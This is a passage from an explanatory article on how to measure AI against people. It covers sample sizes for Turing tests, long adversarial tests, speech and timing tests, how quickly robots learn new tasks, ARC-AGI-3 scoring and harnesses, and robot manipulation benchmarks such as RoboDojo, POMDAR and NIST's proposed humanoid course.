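Suppose judges in a three-party test would pick a certain machine 40% of the time in the long run. It is close to human level but not there, and a useful test should be able to detect the difference from 50%. A common standard is that the test should wrongly fail a truly human-level machine no more than 5% of the time, and should catch the 40% machine at least 80% of the time (this is called 80% power). The number of conversations needed is approximately

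n = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.4 × 0.6)) ÷ (0.5 − 0.4)]² ≈ 153

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The square roots measure how much a single conversation's result varies by chance. With 153 conversations, the machine fails if judges pick it less than about 43% of the time. Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of conversations needed, so telling 50% from 45% takes about 600.

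A test with 36 conversations, as in Finland, would miss the 40% machine about seven times in ten. This is a serious problem if a machine passes whenever the judges' accuracy does not differ significantly from chance, because smaller tests are then easier to pass. With only four conversations, no machine could fail at the 5% level, because judges who were guessing would still be right all four times in one test out of 16, or about 6% of the time.

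"No significant difference" can mean that the machine is as good as people or that the test was too small to tell. The range of plausible values shows which is more likely. The Finnish judges were right in 52% of their verdicts, excluding three undecided ones, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 34% to 69%, so they may have been guessing or may have been able to spot the model two times in three. The result is interesting because the researchers had predicted the opposite, but it is weak evidence that ChatGPT is as convincing as a Finnish person.

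The same problem affects part of the 2025 experiment. Prolific workers picked GPT-4.5 without a persona as the human in 42% of 76 games. This was not significantly below 50%, so Jones and Bergen describe it as indistinguishable from humans in that group, but the same percentage over twice as many games would have been significantly below 50%. Their 15-minute result for LLaMa is more convincing because its interval, about 48% to 64%, rules out more than a small disadvantage.

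A better pass rule would set the lowest acceptable true rate before the test, for example 45%, and pass the machine only if the whole interval lies above it. Passing would then be harder in a small test. Researchers should also account for how verdicts from the same judge tend to resemble each other, so 150 conversations with 150 judges give more information than 150 with 20.

### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet and the long adversarial test

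In 2002, the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. *The Million Dollar Long Bet* gives the stake as $20,000, to go to a charity of the winner's choice. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules, which require much more than a five-minute chat. Three judges each interview the computer and three people by text for two hours apiece, for a total of 24 hours. The judges must not know the people they interview, and everyone may invent a life story.

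To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three people. This second condition prevents the computer from winning only because one person was unconvincing. Three judges are very few, however. A computer with a 30% chance of convincing each judge would convince at least two of them about 22% of the time. The rules call for at least three trials per session but don't specify how many the computer has to pass. If passing one were enough, such a computer would meet the first condition at least once in about half of three-trial sessions.

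No session under these rules appears to have taken place, so the bet is still open. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), a Metaculus question by Matthew Barnett, stood at 85% in Kurzweil's favour in October 2025. The models' success in 15-minute tests makes that plausible, but none of those tests gave each judge eight hours.

Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) uses a stricter version of the two-hour adversarial test in Metaculus' general AI question. All the judges and human participants must have expert knowledge of current AI and how it fails, and the human participants must do their best to show that they are human. These conditions deal with most of the weaknesses of the five-minute tests.

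The pass rule is much more lenient. The machine passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants. With five humans, this means half the judges only have to rank it fifth or higher out of six. Suppose five of ten expert judges correctly name the machine as the least human, and the other five each name a person instead. The machine passes, even though the judges identified it three times as often as they would have by guessing at random, which would be right one time in six.

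The rule also gets easier to pass as the number of humans grows, which its author probably didn't intend. With one human, the machine has to seem more human than that person to half the judges, which is the 50% threshold of an ordinary three-party test. With five, it only has to seem more human than whichever person each judge finds least convincing. Anyone who cites a pass should report how many people took part and how often judges ranked the machine last. A stricter rule for five humans could require the machine's average rank to be no worse than the humans' average, within a margin fixed in advance.

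The Metaculus forecast for this test hardly changed after the results of 2025. In February 2025, just before Jones and Bergen's paper came out, the median date was December 2028. In October it was May 2029. Forecasters apparently saw a large difference between fooling students for five minutes and fooling experts for two hours.

### Speech, timing and a shared room

A robot in a kitchen has to speak, and machines are much easier to recognize in speech than in text. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested nine systems that take in speech and reply in speech. They recorded 28 people talking with the systems for 20 to 60 seconds on everyday topics, then asked 397 listeners to judge whether the second speaker in each recording was human. Listeners called the systems human 7% to 31% of the time, and called real people human up to 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese.

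The human rates are the right comparison because this is a two-party test. Li and colleagues count any rate above 50% as a pass, but a system at 55% would still have been far behind the humans. All nine systems date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

The main problem was how the systems sounded. Their rhythm was too regular, they stressed the wrong words, and they rarely hesitated or breathed audibly. They scored close to people on logic and on remembering what had been said earlier in the short conversation. Listeners who were most familiar with AI were right 79% of the time, compared with 64% for the least familiar, so a voice that passes today may fail once people have heard more AI voices.

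However, the recordings left out some of the hardest parts of conversation. Li and colleagues removed many human dialogues with interruptions, because the systems couldn't produce anything similar, and evened out the pauses between speakers. These steps made the comparison of voices fairer but the test easier for the machines. The listeners also never spoke to the systems, so they couldn't interrupt or ask a trick question. Many other speech benchmarks are even less like conversation. VoiceBench, for example, tests how well voice assistants understand speech, and benchmarks of this kind usually collect answers as text.

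Tests of conversation should measure timing separately. In ordinary conversation, people start replying roughly 200 milliseconds after the other person stops. Preparing even a short reply takes longer than that, so they must be planning it while they listen and predicting when the speaker will finish. A simple voice system waits for a silence of fixed length. A short wait makes it interrupt people who pause to think, while a long one makes every reply feel slow. A test should record both the delay before each reply and how often the robot talks over an unfinished sentence, because either measure alone would be easy to improve by making the other worse. Pairs of people doing the same task in the same room would provide the baseline.

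Interruptions need separate scores for a similar reason. If somebody says "no, the other one", the robot should stop talking and probably stop its arm. If they say "mm-hm", it should carry on, and if they are speaking to a child in the next room, it should ignore them. A robot that stopped at every sound would be infuriating to live with, but it would score perfectly if the test only covered corrections.

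People in a kitchen also talk about things they can both see, which a text chat doesn't test. "Pass me the small one behind the kettle" only makes sense to a listener who knows where the speaker is standing and which objects are in view. A tester could put several similar mugs on a table, have a person ask for them one at a time in their own words, and count how often the robot picks the right one and how many questions it asks first. A human helper would then take the same test with a different speaker. Some requests should be ambiguous, such as "the blue mug" when there are two, to check whether the robot asks which one. The robot can point to its choice instead of lifting it, so that a clumsy gripper doesn't lower its score for understanding. Psychologists have long used similar matching games with pairs of people, who typically need fewer words each round as they settle on names for things,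 so a robot that needs the full description every time lacks part of the human skill.

Testing memory across meetings requires a second visit. On the first day, the householder could mention that the green pan is for fish and that the good glasses go on the top shelf, then a week later ask the robot to put everything "where it goes". One of these facts should change between the visits, and the robot should be told, to check that it uses the newer one. A human helper would get the same two visits. Perfect recall of a minute-long recording, roughly what current speech tests require, doesn't show that a system can remember and update facts over a week.

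### Imitation or purpose

Many researchers object that the Turing test rewards the wrong thing. An August 2026 article in *Science* called for a fundamental rethink of how people evaluate AI. According to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), an announcement from CHIA, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, the article rejects the question of whether a system can imitate, match or replace a human.

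The 2025 experiment supports the objection. Not knowing something was one of the most reliable signs of a human witness, so a language model has to feign ignorance to pass. Using slang also helps. Neither would be useful in a robot that gives someone their medication instructions, and being deliberately vague to seem human would make it worse at the job.

Jones and Bergen reply that tricks of style can't explain a pass in a three-party test, since the machine has to seem more human than half of the real people it is compared with. This is partly convincing. A good judge would quickly catch a machine without broad language ability, but most of their judges made small talk, which doesn't demand much breadth. The long adversarial test measures breadth better because experts can spend two hours looking for something the machine can't do.

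For a working robot, it usually makes more sense to score whether the conversation achieved its purpose. The tester chooses the purpose beforehand, such as getting the right mug to the right person or taking a message correctly. Someone who doesn't know whether a robot or a person was helping then checks the outcome. The human helpers should have the same information as the robot, so if it hears the householder through a microphone in a noisy room, they should too. The score is the share of conversations that succeed, reported with the time they took and the number of times the householder had to repeat something. A robot can then score well even if it sounds like a robot, and doing better than a person doesn't count as a failure to imitate one.

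This method works less well when a conversation has no clear result. An elderly person who talks with a robot for company may want something close to human conversation, and no checklist would show whether they got it. The tester could ask them afterwards whether they would like to talk to the robot again, and ask the same about a human visitor. People tend to be polite about a new machine, so the tester would get better evidence by checking whether they start another conversation with it a month later.

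## Testing how fast a robot learns a new task

Two robots may fold shirts equally well even if one needed 50 demonstrations to learn and the other needed 50,000. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, distinguishes skill at a task from the ability to learn new ones. Chollet argued that developers can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so skill alone is poor evidence that a system can learn anything else. A chess program can beat every human player and still be unable to learn draughts. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew beforehand and how much experience it received.

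Robots show the same pattern. *Introducing S1* (2026), the startup Skild AI's announcement of its latest robot foundation model, cites research in which policies trained from scratch on enough data for one task matched the best performance of policies that started from a foundation model. Skild concludes that the main purpose of broad training is to make the next task quicker to learn. Testing only final performance on a task would not show that advantage.

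### Measuring learning cost

A tester can measure how fast a robot learns by recording how many demonstrations, or how much practice or data, it needs to reach a set success rate on a new task. The tester chooses a task that the robot's training did not include, uses a fixed teaching method, and records how much the robot and a group of people each need to reach that rate. The tester then changes the objects and tests the robot and the people again, to check that they learned the task and not just one arrangement of it.

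Testers can't easily be sure that a task is new to a robot when its training data contains millions of scenes. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (2026) describes a robot that learned to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush and then, when handed a dustpan, lifted the block with it instead. The company searched descriptions of 1,891,392 training scenes and found no close match for this behavior. But such a search can miss a similar movement described in different words. A safer method is to have an outsider invent the task after the developers have finished training.

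The robot and the people should get the same teaching, because the form of teaching can greatly change the result. On tasks that weren't in its training data, Skild's model completed 66% of steps after one video, while a comparison model given only language instructions completed 9%. Teleoperated demonstrations give a robot more information than a person gets from watching a teacher, because they record the exact movements of the robot's own arms.

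The success rate a test requires matters almost as much. When Skild trained the comparison model on extra demonstrations of each new task, it needed roughly 380 to reach 66% and 2,000 to reach 86%. Going from 66% to 86% took about four times as many demonstrations as reaching 66%, so a developer who chose the lower threshold would seem to have a much faster learner. Testers can avoid this by publishing the success rate at several amounts of teaching.

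Demonstrations also vary in length. Generalist's demonstrations last 3 to 12 seconds and Skild's last up to ten minutes, so anyone reporting the number of demonstrations should also give their total time.

People can't unlearn a task, which makes them harder to test than robots. A tester can restore a robot to its original state and teach it again with five demonstrations, then with ten. With people, the tester needs a new group for each number of demonstrations, or has to alternate demonstrations and attempts until each person succeeds. People also learn from their attempts when the two alternate, so the robot should get the same number of attempts and be allowed to learn from them.

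Skild's own experiments are a useful model for the final retest. Its engineers moved the objects by 15 cm, then by 30 cm, then swapped them for others with the same use. Finally, they arranged the scene so that the robot had to make half its movements with the other arm. Performance dropped substantially only at that last stage, when the robot could no longer follow the plan shown in the demonstration. Skild ran at least some of these tests on a task its model had already learned, but a learning test should apply the changes to the new task.

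As an example with invented numbers, suppose a robot needs 150 demonstrations to learn to close a buckled backpack 80% of the time, and people need two. The ratio of robot to human demonstrations is 150 ÷ 2 = 75. Now suppose both learn to close four more bags, each with a different fastening, and what they learned on the first bag helps them with the others.

| Task (invented numbers) | Robot's demonstrations | Person's demonstrations | Ratio |
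|---|---|---|---|
| First bag | 150 | 2 | 75 |
| Each later bag | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| All five bags | 210 | 6 | 35 |

All three ratios are correct. The 75 matters most to a factory that packs one kind of bag, while the 15 matters more to a household, where new objects keep arriving. If the developers trained the robot on all five bags at once, they couldn't assign the 210 demonstrations to particular bags, and only the total would be meaningful. The ratio is also sensitive to small changes in how many demonstrations people need. If they needed three for the first bag instead of two, the 75 would drop to 50, so the tester should average over a fair number of people.

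### Counting prior experience

People need only two demonstrations because they have handled buckles, straps and bags for years. A robot foundation model has also been trained on earlier data, and deciding how to count this training and people's experience is the hardest part of the comparison.

Generalist trained GEN-1, the predecessor of its current model, on half a million hours of real-world data, according to The Robot Report. At 16 waking hours a day, that is about 86 years of a person's life, and the largest dataset in Skild's experiments, 100,000 hours, is about 17. By this count, robots have at least as much experience as a young adult but still learn physical tasks less reliably.

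An hour of recordings made for robots isn't equivalent to an hour of human life, though. The recordings are full of hands at work, whereas people spend much of their lives sitting, reading or talking. People also feel what they touch and choose what to try next. And if Moravec was right, they inherit the results of a very long period of natural selection, which no one knows how to convert into hours.

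An employer can reasonably ignore how much a robot or a new worker had to learn before arriving, because the employer pays only to teach the next job. All copies of a robot can also share one round of training, while each person has to grow up separately.

A test of whether robots learn as well as people needs to account for prior experience, because developers could make a robot learn the test task faster by adding similar tasks to its training data. Generalist describes its own result as "closer to reminding the model of something it nearly knows". The same may be true of a person with a new backpack, but it means we can't tell a good learner from a well-prepared one by learning speed alone.

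The most practical solution is to report how much training the new task required alongside the amount and type of earlier training, without combining them into one number. The tester can also choose tasks that are unfamiliar to both the robot and the people it is compared with, such as opening a latch designed for the test, and ask the people afterwards whether they had used anything like it before.

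### ARC-AGI-3, a comparison on screen

Chollet's solution was to use puzzles that require only knowledge almost everyone has. The latest version is ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games that the ARC Prize Foundation introduced in March (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). It is the clearest current comparison of how efficiently people and machines learn something new, although it involves no robot.

Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The games rely on basic ideas about objects, shapes, physics and other agents, and contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Of the 135 games, 110 are private so that developers can't prepare for them.

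The score depends on how many actions a player takes to complete each level, compared with a human baseline. If the baseline is 10 actions and a machine takes 20, it earns (10 ÷ 20)², or 25%, for that level. With 100 actions it earns 1%. Later levels count for more. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that thinking between moves does not lower the score, so the test measures how much experience a system needs with the game, not how much computing it does.

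The foundation tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco on 414 candidate games, and a typical attempt lasted seven or eight minutes. Only first attempts counted, since a second would partly measure memory. Ten people tried each game, and it qualified only if at least two of them completed it. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is therefore true because of how it selected them, and an average person would score less. The baseline for each level is the median among those who finished it, which makes it harder to match than the median among everyone who tried.

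Machines have improved quickly on this test. The best score at launch was 0.5%. By July it was 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the *harness*, the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company, lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories.

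Comparisons between models should use the Standard score. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) reports that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although only the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown that changing the set-up to preserve reasoning and compress the history could triple scores.

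The Provider Adapter arguably allows a fairer comparison with people, who also remember what they were thinking a move ago. With it, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, but it cost much more than the human players. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while the foundation paid its human players about $13 per game they tried, before bonuses.

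The companies may have prepared for this kind of game. The foundation believes that developers' models had, deliberately or not, trained heavily on material resembling its two earlier benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used the puzzles' standard colour code without being told it. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 differ from the public ones to make such preparation harder, but outsiders can't inspect Astra's training data. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gave another reason for caution in July, before Astra's release, when it reported that AI systems struggled to learn from experience in a complex board game.

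Even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would leave physical learning almost untested. Nothing in the games moves until the player acts, each key works as intended, and some games have an undo button. The hard part is working out what to do. A robot learning to crack an egg may know what to do from the first demonstration and still not know how hard to squeeze, and it can't undo the mistake if it breaks the yolk.

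Counting actions doesn't work well for robots either. Generalist's model produces 100 movement commands per second, so a ten-second task takes about 1,000, and a robot that used 900 would not necessarily have learned the task better. The equivalent measure for a robot is the number of demonstrations and practice attempts it needs.

### Learning from one demonstration

Robots have traditionally needed many demonstrations to learn a task. Benjie Holson, who designed a set of household challenges for robots, says in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* that somebody usually teleoperates the robot through a task hundreds of times. Physical Intelligence's 176 examples of turning a sock inside out fit that description. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, report that Google DeepMind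 needed far more to teach a robot to lace a shoe. The robot succeeded 70% of the time on an easy version after 2,000 demonstrations, and only 40% of the time on a messier version after 3,000.

In August 2026, Generalist and Skild each announced a model that could learn a new task from a single demonstration. Both use *in-context learning*, in which the model takes the demonstration as input, like an example in a chatbot prompt, and its weights don't change.

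Generalist tested GEN-1.5 on ten short tasks, such as opening a jar, handling a zip and taking money out of a wallet. After one demonstration, usually recorded by a person holding a pair of robot grippers, the model succeeded 59% of the time on average. With about 50 demonstrations per task, or five minutes of data, and a small amount of extra training, it reached 83%.

Those five minutes look like a large improvement on GEN-1, which needed about an hour of robot data for each new task, according to Robotics & Automation News (2026). However, Generalist claimed 99% success rates for GEN-1 on certain tasks, so the two figures apply to different success thresholds, and part of the reduction probably comes from accepting more failures.

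Skild's S1 attempts longer jobs, some of which took ten minutes. From one video of a person at work, it potted a plant, cooked a pancake, made pour-over coffee and assembled a kit, none of which its training had included, according to the company. For the plant, moving furniture and setting up took 22 minutes, and the robot first moved autonomously 11 minutes after recording then began.

S1's 66% is harder to interpret than Generalist's 59% because it is the average success rate per *step*. When the robot failed a step, a person intervened so that the engineers could grade the next one. If a job had ten steps and each succeeded independently 66% of the time, the robot would finish the whole job unaided in only 0.66¹⁰, or about 1.6%, of attempts. The true rate may be much higher, because steps are not independent and S1 sometimes recovers from its own mistakes. But a per-step average doesn't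 measure how often the plant ends up in the pot, which is what a householder would want to know.

Both results come from the companies' own tests, and no outsider appears to have repeated either. Humanoid Guide's *Generalist unveils GEN-1.5 for one shot physical learning* (2026) says that Generalist's claim has not been independently validated. DataNorth AI's *Skild AI launches S1* (2026) says that Skild has not released its benchmark, the number of trials or any error bars. Neither company reports how people did on the same tasks after the same demonstration, so nobody can calculate a learning-cost ratio from these results. Most adults would probably succeed with a jar or a zip nearly every time.

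The claims are still worth taking seriously, because both companies published unflattering failure rates and one demonstration is very little teaching by the standards of a year earlier. The results support the view that robots can now pick up the outline of a simple task almost at once, but they don't show that a robot can learn to do one well that quickly.

### Other evidence on few demonstrations and transfer

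Academic work supports the same idea. TechRadar's *A robot just learned 1,000 tasks in a single day* describes a study in *Science Robotics* in which researchers taught a robot 1,000 tasks, including placing, folding and inserting objects, from one demonstration each. Fox News describes the team as academic scientists, so support for the idea doesn't come only from companies with a product to sell. However, the number of tasks taught doesn't measure how much training the robot needs to learn a task unless it comes with a success rate for each. *Robots Acquire Manipulation Skills in Seconds from a Single Human Video* (2026) describes a method that turns one video of a person into robot movements without retraining.

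The evidence on transfer between tasks is more mixed. The Toyota Research Institute compared a model trained on many tasks, then adapted to each one, with specialist models each trained on a single task. Rivière and Denain report that the broad model matched or beat the specialists on nearly all tasks, across 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. Learning many tasks therefore seems to help a robot learn the next one, or at least not to hurt.

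But Rivière and Denain also found that companies rarely demonstrate transfer, and they advise against assuming it unless someone has explicitly shown it. Working robots can have narrow skills. According to Understanding AI, Galbot had to train its pharmacy robot on each new item in the warehouse, even though the task (taking a box off a shelf) stayed the same. The training took only about five minutes per item, which is practical for a pharmacy but would soon become annoying in a home.

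### A new recipe as a test

Rivière and Denain propose a cooking task that would test this kind of learning well. A robot must first be able to make a simple sandwich, a pasta dish and a salad, including the chopping and peeling. It must then learn new recipes of the same types from fewer than ten demonstrations. For example, a robot that can make spaghetti bolognese should quickly learn carbonara.

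The condition limits the teaching and also sets how different the new task is from the old ones. Carbonara reuses the boiling and draining but adds an egg sauce that scrambles if the pan is too hot, so the robot can't just repeat what it knows. The robot can pass while being less reliable than an average person, as long as it doesn't badly overcook the pasta or drop much food.

When Rivière and Denain published their review in February 2026, no robot had met the condition or attempted the part about new recipes. The closest result since then is S1's pancake, which came from one video and included a flip the robot had never practised. But that is a single dish, and Skild did not show the robot building on a set of recipes it had already mastered.

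The condition still needs a success rate and a human comparison. A tester could require eight acceptable dishes out of ten and have a cook who doesn't work for the developer choose the recipe on the day. The human group would be adults who can already make bolognese but have never made carbonara. They would watch the same demonstrations as the robot. For the retest, everyone would get a different pan and hob, and eggs of another size. Many of the adults would probably need only one demonstration, so a robot that passed after nine could still have a learning-cost ratio of about 9.

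## Choosing physical tasks and measuring people on them

The best robot policies succeed in about 89% of their attempts on one well-known set of simulated tasks and about 12% on another. These numbers show how close robots are to people only if the tester also states where the tasks came from and how well people do on them. In a sound test, the tester draws tasks from a stated domain, standardises the objects and starting positions, measures the human reference group on the same apparatus, and only then scores the robot.

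### Drawing tasks from a domain

The domain is the full set of tasks that a claim covers, such as the chores of an ordinary household. The tester should list these tasks, ideally with how often people do each one, and pick from the list at random. Developers who choose the tasks themselves tend to favour ones that suit their robot, and a sceptic could fill a test with tasks that no robot can do.

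*RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark for two-armed robots, shows how much a success rate depends on the choice of tasks. Its real-world part has 18 tasks, with ten attempts at each. The best policy, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, succeeded in 23 of 180 attempts, or 12.8%. Eleven of those successes came from two tasks, stacking bowls and standing bottles upright. Its success rate was 55% on those two tasks and 7.5% on the other 16.

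Few benchmarks choose their tasks at random. *A Benchmark of Dexterity for Anthropomorphic Robotic Hands* (Liconti, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) takes its tasks from published classifications of human hand movements, which list 14 ways of moving an object within the hand and 33 ways of gripping one. This is a good basis for claims about hands but would be a poor one for claims about housework, because people doing housework use some of those grips all day and others almost never.

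A task that the robot's body can't do should stay in the test and count as a failure. If the tester drops it, the score rises without any change in the robot.

### Standardising objects and starting positions

A cup placed five centimetres further away can turn a success into a failure, so every robot and person should start from the same set of object layouts. In RoboDojo's real-world tests, a frame fixes the positions of the arms, cameras and lights. Before each attempt, an evaluator sees a transparent image of the required layout laid over the live camera feed and moves the objects until the two match. Three evaluators then score the recording independently, under a double-blind protocol.

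Objects are harder to standardise because manufacturers stop selling them. Liconti and colleagues note that a set of household objects used by many laboratories has become difficult to buy. They designed their own apparatus so that anyone with an ordinary 3D printer can make it. Printing works well for rods, wheels and spheres but can't produce shirts or tomatoes, so a household test still needs a shopping list with exact brands and sizes.

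If the arrangement never changes, a policy can do well by learning that one arrangement. *XPolicyLab* (Tianxing Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists results for RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark of 50 two-armed tasks. The success rate of FastWAM, the leading policy in the standard scenes, fell from 77.8% there to 1.9% in randomised scenes. The success rate of π0.5, which came third in the standard scenes, fell from 70.7% to 46.0%.

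The tester can avoid this by preparing a varied set of arrangements in advance and using the same set for everyone. Some should stay secret until the test. RoboDojo has hidden layouts, but it uses them only to check submissions, and its main scores come from layouts that developers can study. The hidden layouts would be a better basis for the main scores.

### Measuring people on the same apparatus

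People should do the same tasks as the robots, from the same starting positions, with the same time limit and the same rule for success. Assuming that people would score 100% is often nearly right for everyday chores, but it can be wrong for tasks with tight tolerances, and it doesn't show how long people take.

Liconti and colleagues had six people do each task by hand three times. The participants saw the starting position and the goal but got no advice on how to reach it. Six people are enough to show that a task is possible and roughly how long it takes, but too few to show how much ordinary adults vary. One slow participant would also noticeably shift the average.

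Practice also has to be equal. In that study, the person controlling the robot hand had five practice attempts at each task before the 20 that counted, while participants made three attempts, all of which counted toward the human average. This slightly favours the robot. A tester could give everyone the same number of practice attempts, or count only everyone's first attempts.

### Three measurements instead of two

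Comparing a person with an autonomous robot shows the size of the gap but not its cause. The robot's body may be unable to do the task, or the body may be capable but the policy controls it badly. A third measurement, in which a person does the task by teleoperating the robot, separates these causes.

Suppose people hang up a shirt in 19 of 20 attempts by hand and in 12 of 20 when they control the robot remotely, while the robot's own policy succeeds in 3 of 20 (the numbers are invented). Success falls 35 points, from 95% to 60%, when people have to work through the robot's body, because of physical limits such as thick fingers or a missing sense of touch. It falls another 45 points, to 15%, when the policy replaces them, because of the limits of control. A company with these results would gain more from improving its policy than from redesigning the hand, although it would eventually need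 to do both.

The teleoperated score is only a lower bound on what the robot's body can do, because the operator also has to cope with the remote-control equipment. There may be a delay, the cameras may show the wrong angle, and the operator usually can't feel what the robot touches. Liconti and colleagues measured part of this effect by controlling the same robot hand in two ways. Scores were consistently lower when a headset tracked the operator's fingers than when the operator wore motion-capture gloves, mainly because some fingers blocked the headset's view of others.

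A fourth measurement, in which a person does the task while holding the robot's grippers, would reduce the problem. Generalist already records demonstrations this way. The person uses the robot's fingers but has a normal view and no delay, and can feel some of the forces through the handles. If people do well with the handheld grippers but badly over the remote link, the link or the robot's arms are probably the cause.

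The operators should be experts, since a beginner's mistakes would look like faults in the robot's body. The people working by hand should come from the reference group specified in the claim. Because these are different groups, it's best to have the operators do the tasks by hand too, to check that they aren't unusually good with their hands.

### RoboDojo and the limits of control

RoboDojo provides the clearest measurement of the control gap so far. Its operators, each with more than 1,500 hours of experience, moved a pair of arms identical to the robot's, and the robot copied them. They succeeded in every attempt at all 18 real-world tasks, which include inserting a charger, hanging up mugs and packing a backpack. On the same robots, π0.5 had a success rate of 12.8%. Press reports that "humans" got full marks are correct only for people controlling robots, because nobody did the tasks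 by hand.

The result probably exaggerates how good the robots' bodies are. RoboDojo trains policies on 100 teleoperated demonstrations of each task, so a task that the arms couldn't physically do couldn't have been included. The perfect human score therefore shows that control is the main limit on these tasks, but not that the same arms could do most of what people do.

The 12.8% isn't the limit of current policies either. π0.5 dates from April 2025, and the ranking doesn't include Physical Intelligence's later models. The policies also had only about an hour of demonstrations per task.

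The simulated part of RoboDojo has 42 tasks in five groups, which test precision, memory, long sequences, changed scenes and new combinations of familiar skills. The best policy in July completed 8.8% of its attempts. By 4 August, according to *XPolicyLab*, a newer policy had reached 14.9%, while the best real-world result was still 12.8%. Three expert operators using virtual-reality equipment completed 76% of their attempts.

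People therefore failed about a quarter of the simulated attempts, and 36% of those that required precision. These operators had helped to build the benchmark's training data, so inexperience can't explain the failures. The equipment and the simulator probably caused many of them. The simulated tasks differ from the real-world ones, so the difference between the two human scores doesn't directly measure that effect, but 76% is clearly not the upper limit of human skill.

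The largest gap was on new combinations of familiar skills. Operators succeeded 80% of the time, while none of the 30 policies tested in July exceeded 2%. A policy trained on thousands of grasps might still fail when told to pick up a particular object for the first time. This is a reason for caution about the companies' claims of learning from one demonstration, although the tests are different and those companies' models weren't among the 30.

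RoboDojo also gives partial credit for unfinished attempts, which raises π0.5's real-world score to 22.9 out of 100. π0.5 earned 28 points for filling a pen holder without completing the task once. Partial credit is mainly useful to engineers who want to see where a policy fails.

### POMDAR and the limits of the hand

POMDAR, a benchmark by Liconti and colleagues, has 18 tasks. Twelve involve moving an object within the hand, and six involve only gripping and relocating one. In one type of task, the hand has to twist an object back and forth while pulling it up a rod, past notches that require increasingly large twists. The apparatus blocks most ways of cheating, such as letting gravity turn the object or bracing it against the palm.

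The score for each task combines success and speed:

Score = 0.8 × correctness + 0.2 × (average human time ÷ robot's time)

Correctness runs from 0 to 1 and is, for example, the share of notches that the hand gets past. A hand that always succeeds scores 1 if it is as fast as the average participant, about 0.87 if it takes three times as long, and 0.8 + 0.02 = 0.82 if it takes ten times as long. A fairly slow hand therefore scores only slightly higher than a very slow one, and 0.82 is easy to misread as 82% of human ability. The researchers chose these weights because robot hands still struggle to finish such tasks at all, but anyone quoting a score should give correctness and speed separately.

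Researchers tested one robot hand in four versions, made by locking some of its joints. The simplest had two working fingers and five movable joints, and the full hand had five fingers and 16 joints. A person controlled every version remotely. The full hand generally did best, but the benefit depended on the task. A third finger made gripping much more secure, while going from three fingers to five added little unless the fingers could also spread sideways. Some tasks, including one with chopsticks, were possible only for versions with enough sideways movement in the thumb or fingers. No version could do all the rotation tasks reliably.

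POMDAR tests people working by hand and through a robot, but it doesn't test an autonomous policy. RoboDojo tests human operators and autonomous policies on a robot, but nobody working by hand. Their results can't be combined because they use different robots and tasks. A laboratory could cheaply add the measurement missing from RoboDojo by asking 20 adults to do its 18 real-world tasks by hand at a table.

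### NIST's proposed baseline

The United States' National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) designed the tests for the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition for rescue robots run by the American defence research agency. NIST's *Humanoid Robot Baseline Performance Benchmark*, proposed in April 2026, describes that competition as the last rigorous comparison of humanoids' performance. Aaron Prather of the standards body ASTM International points out in The Robot Report's *NIST proposes a baseline performance benchmark for humanoid robots* (2026) that billions of dollars have gone into humanoids since the competition without any agreed way to measure them, and that "marketing videos have filled the gap."

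NIST proposes a compact course that tests walking, handling objects, doing both together and working in confined spaces, along with a little reasoning. Most of the tasks come from test methods it has already standardised. NIST will give the apparatus to some American manufacturers and test centres and publish the designs for everyone else. It has published no robot results yet, and in April it was still asking manufacturers whether these were the right tasks. *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, a robotics newsletter, mentions plans to show humanoid challenges with NIST at a conference in California in December 2026.

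The course is meant to measure the minimum that a buyer should expect from a commercial humanoid. A robot could pass all of it and still be far below human level, so the benchmark will be more useful for identifying weak robots than for measuring how far the best ones fall short. It also has no human baseline, which NIST could easily add by sending people through the same course.

The publication plans are a bigger weakness. Manufacturers may run the tests themselves, and NIST intends to combine the results to show the state of the art, under agreements that protect the companies' intellectual property. The public would learn what humanoids can do in general, but a buyer might not learn which robot achieved which result.

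### Why one benchmark gives 89% and another 12%

Stanford's 2026 AI Index, an annual review of the field, reports success rates of 89.4% on RLBench and 12.4% on BEHAVIOR-1K, even though both benchmarks run in simulation and involve household objects.

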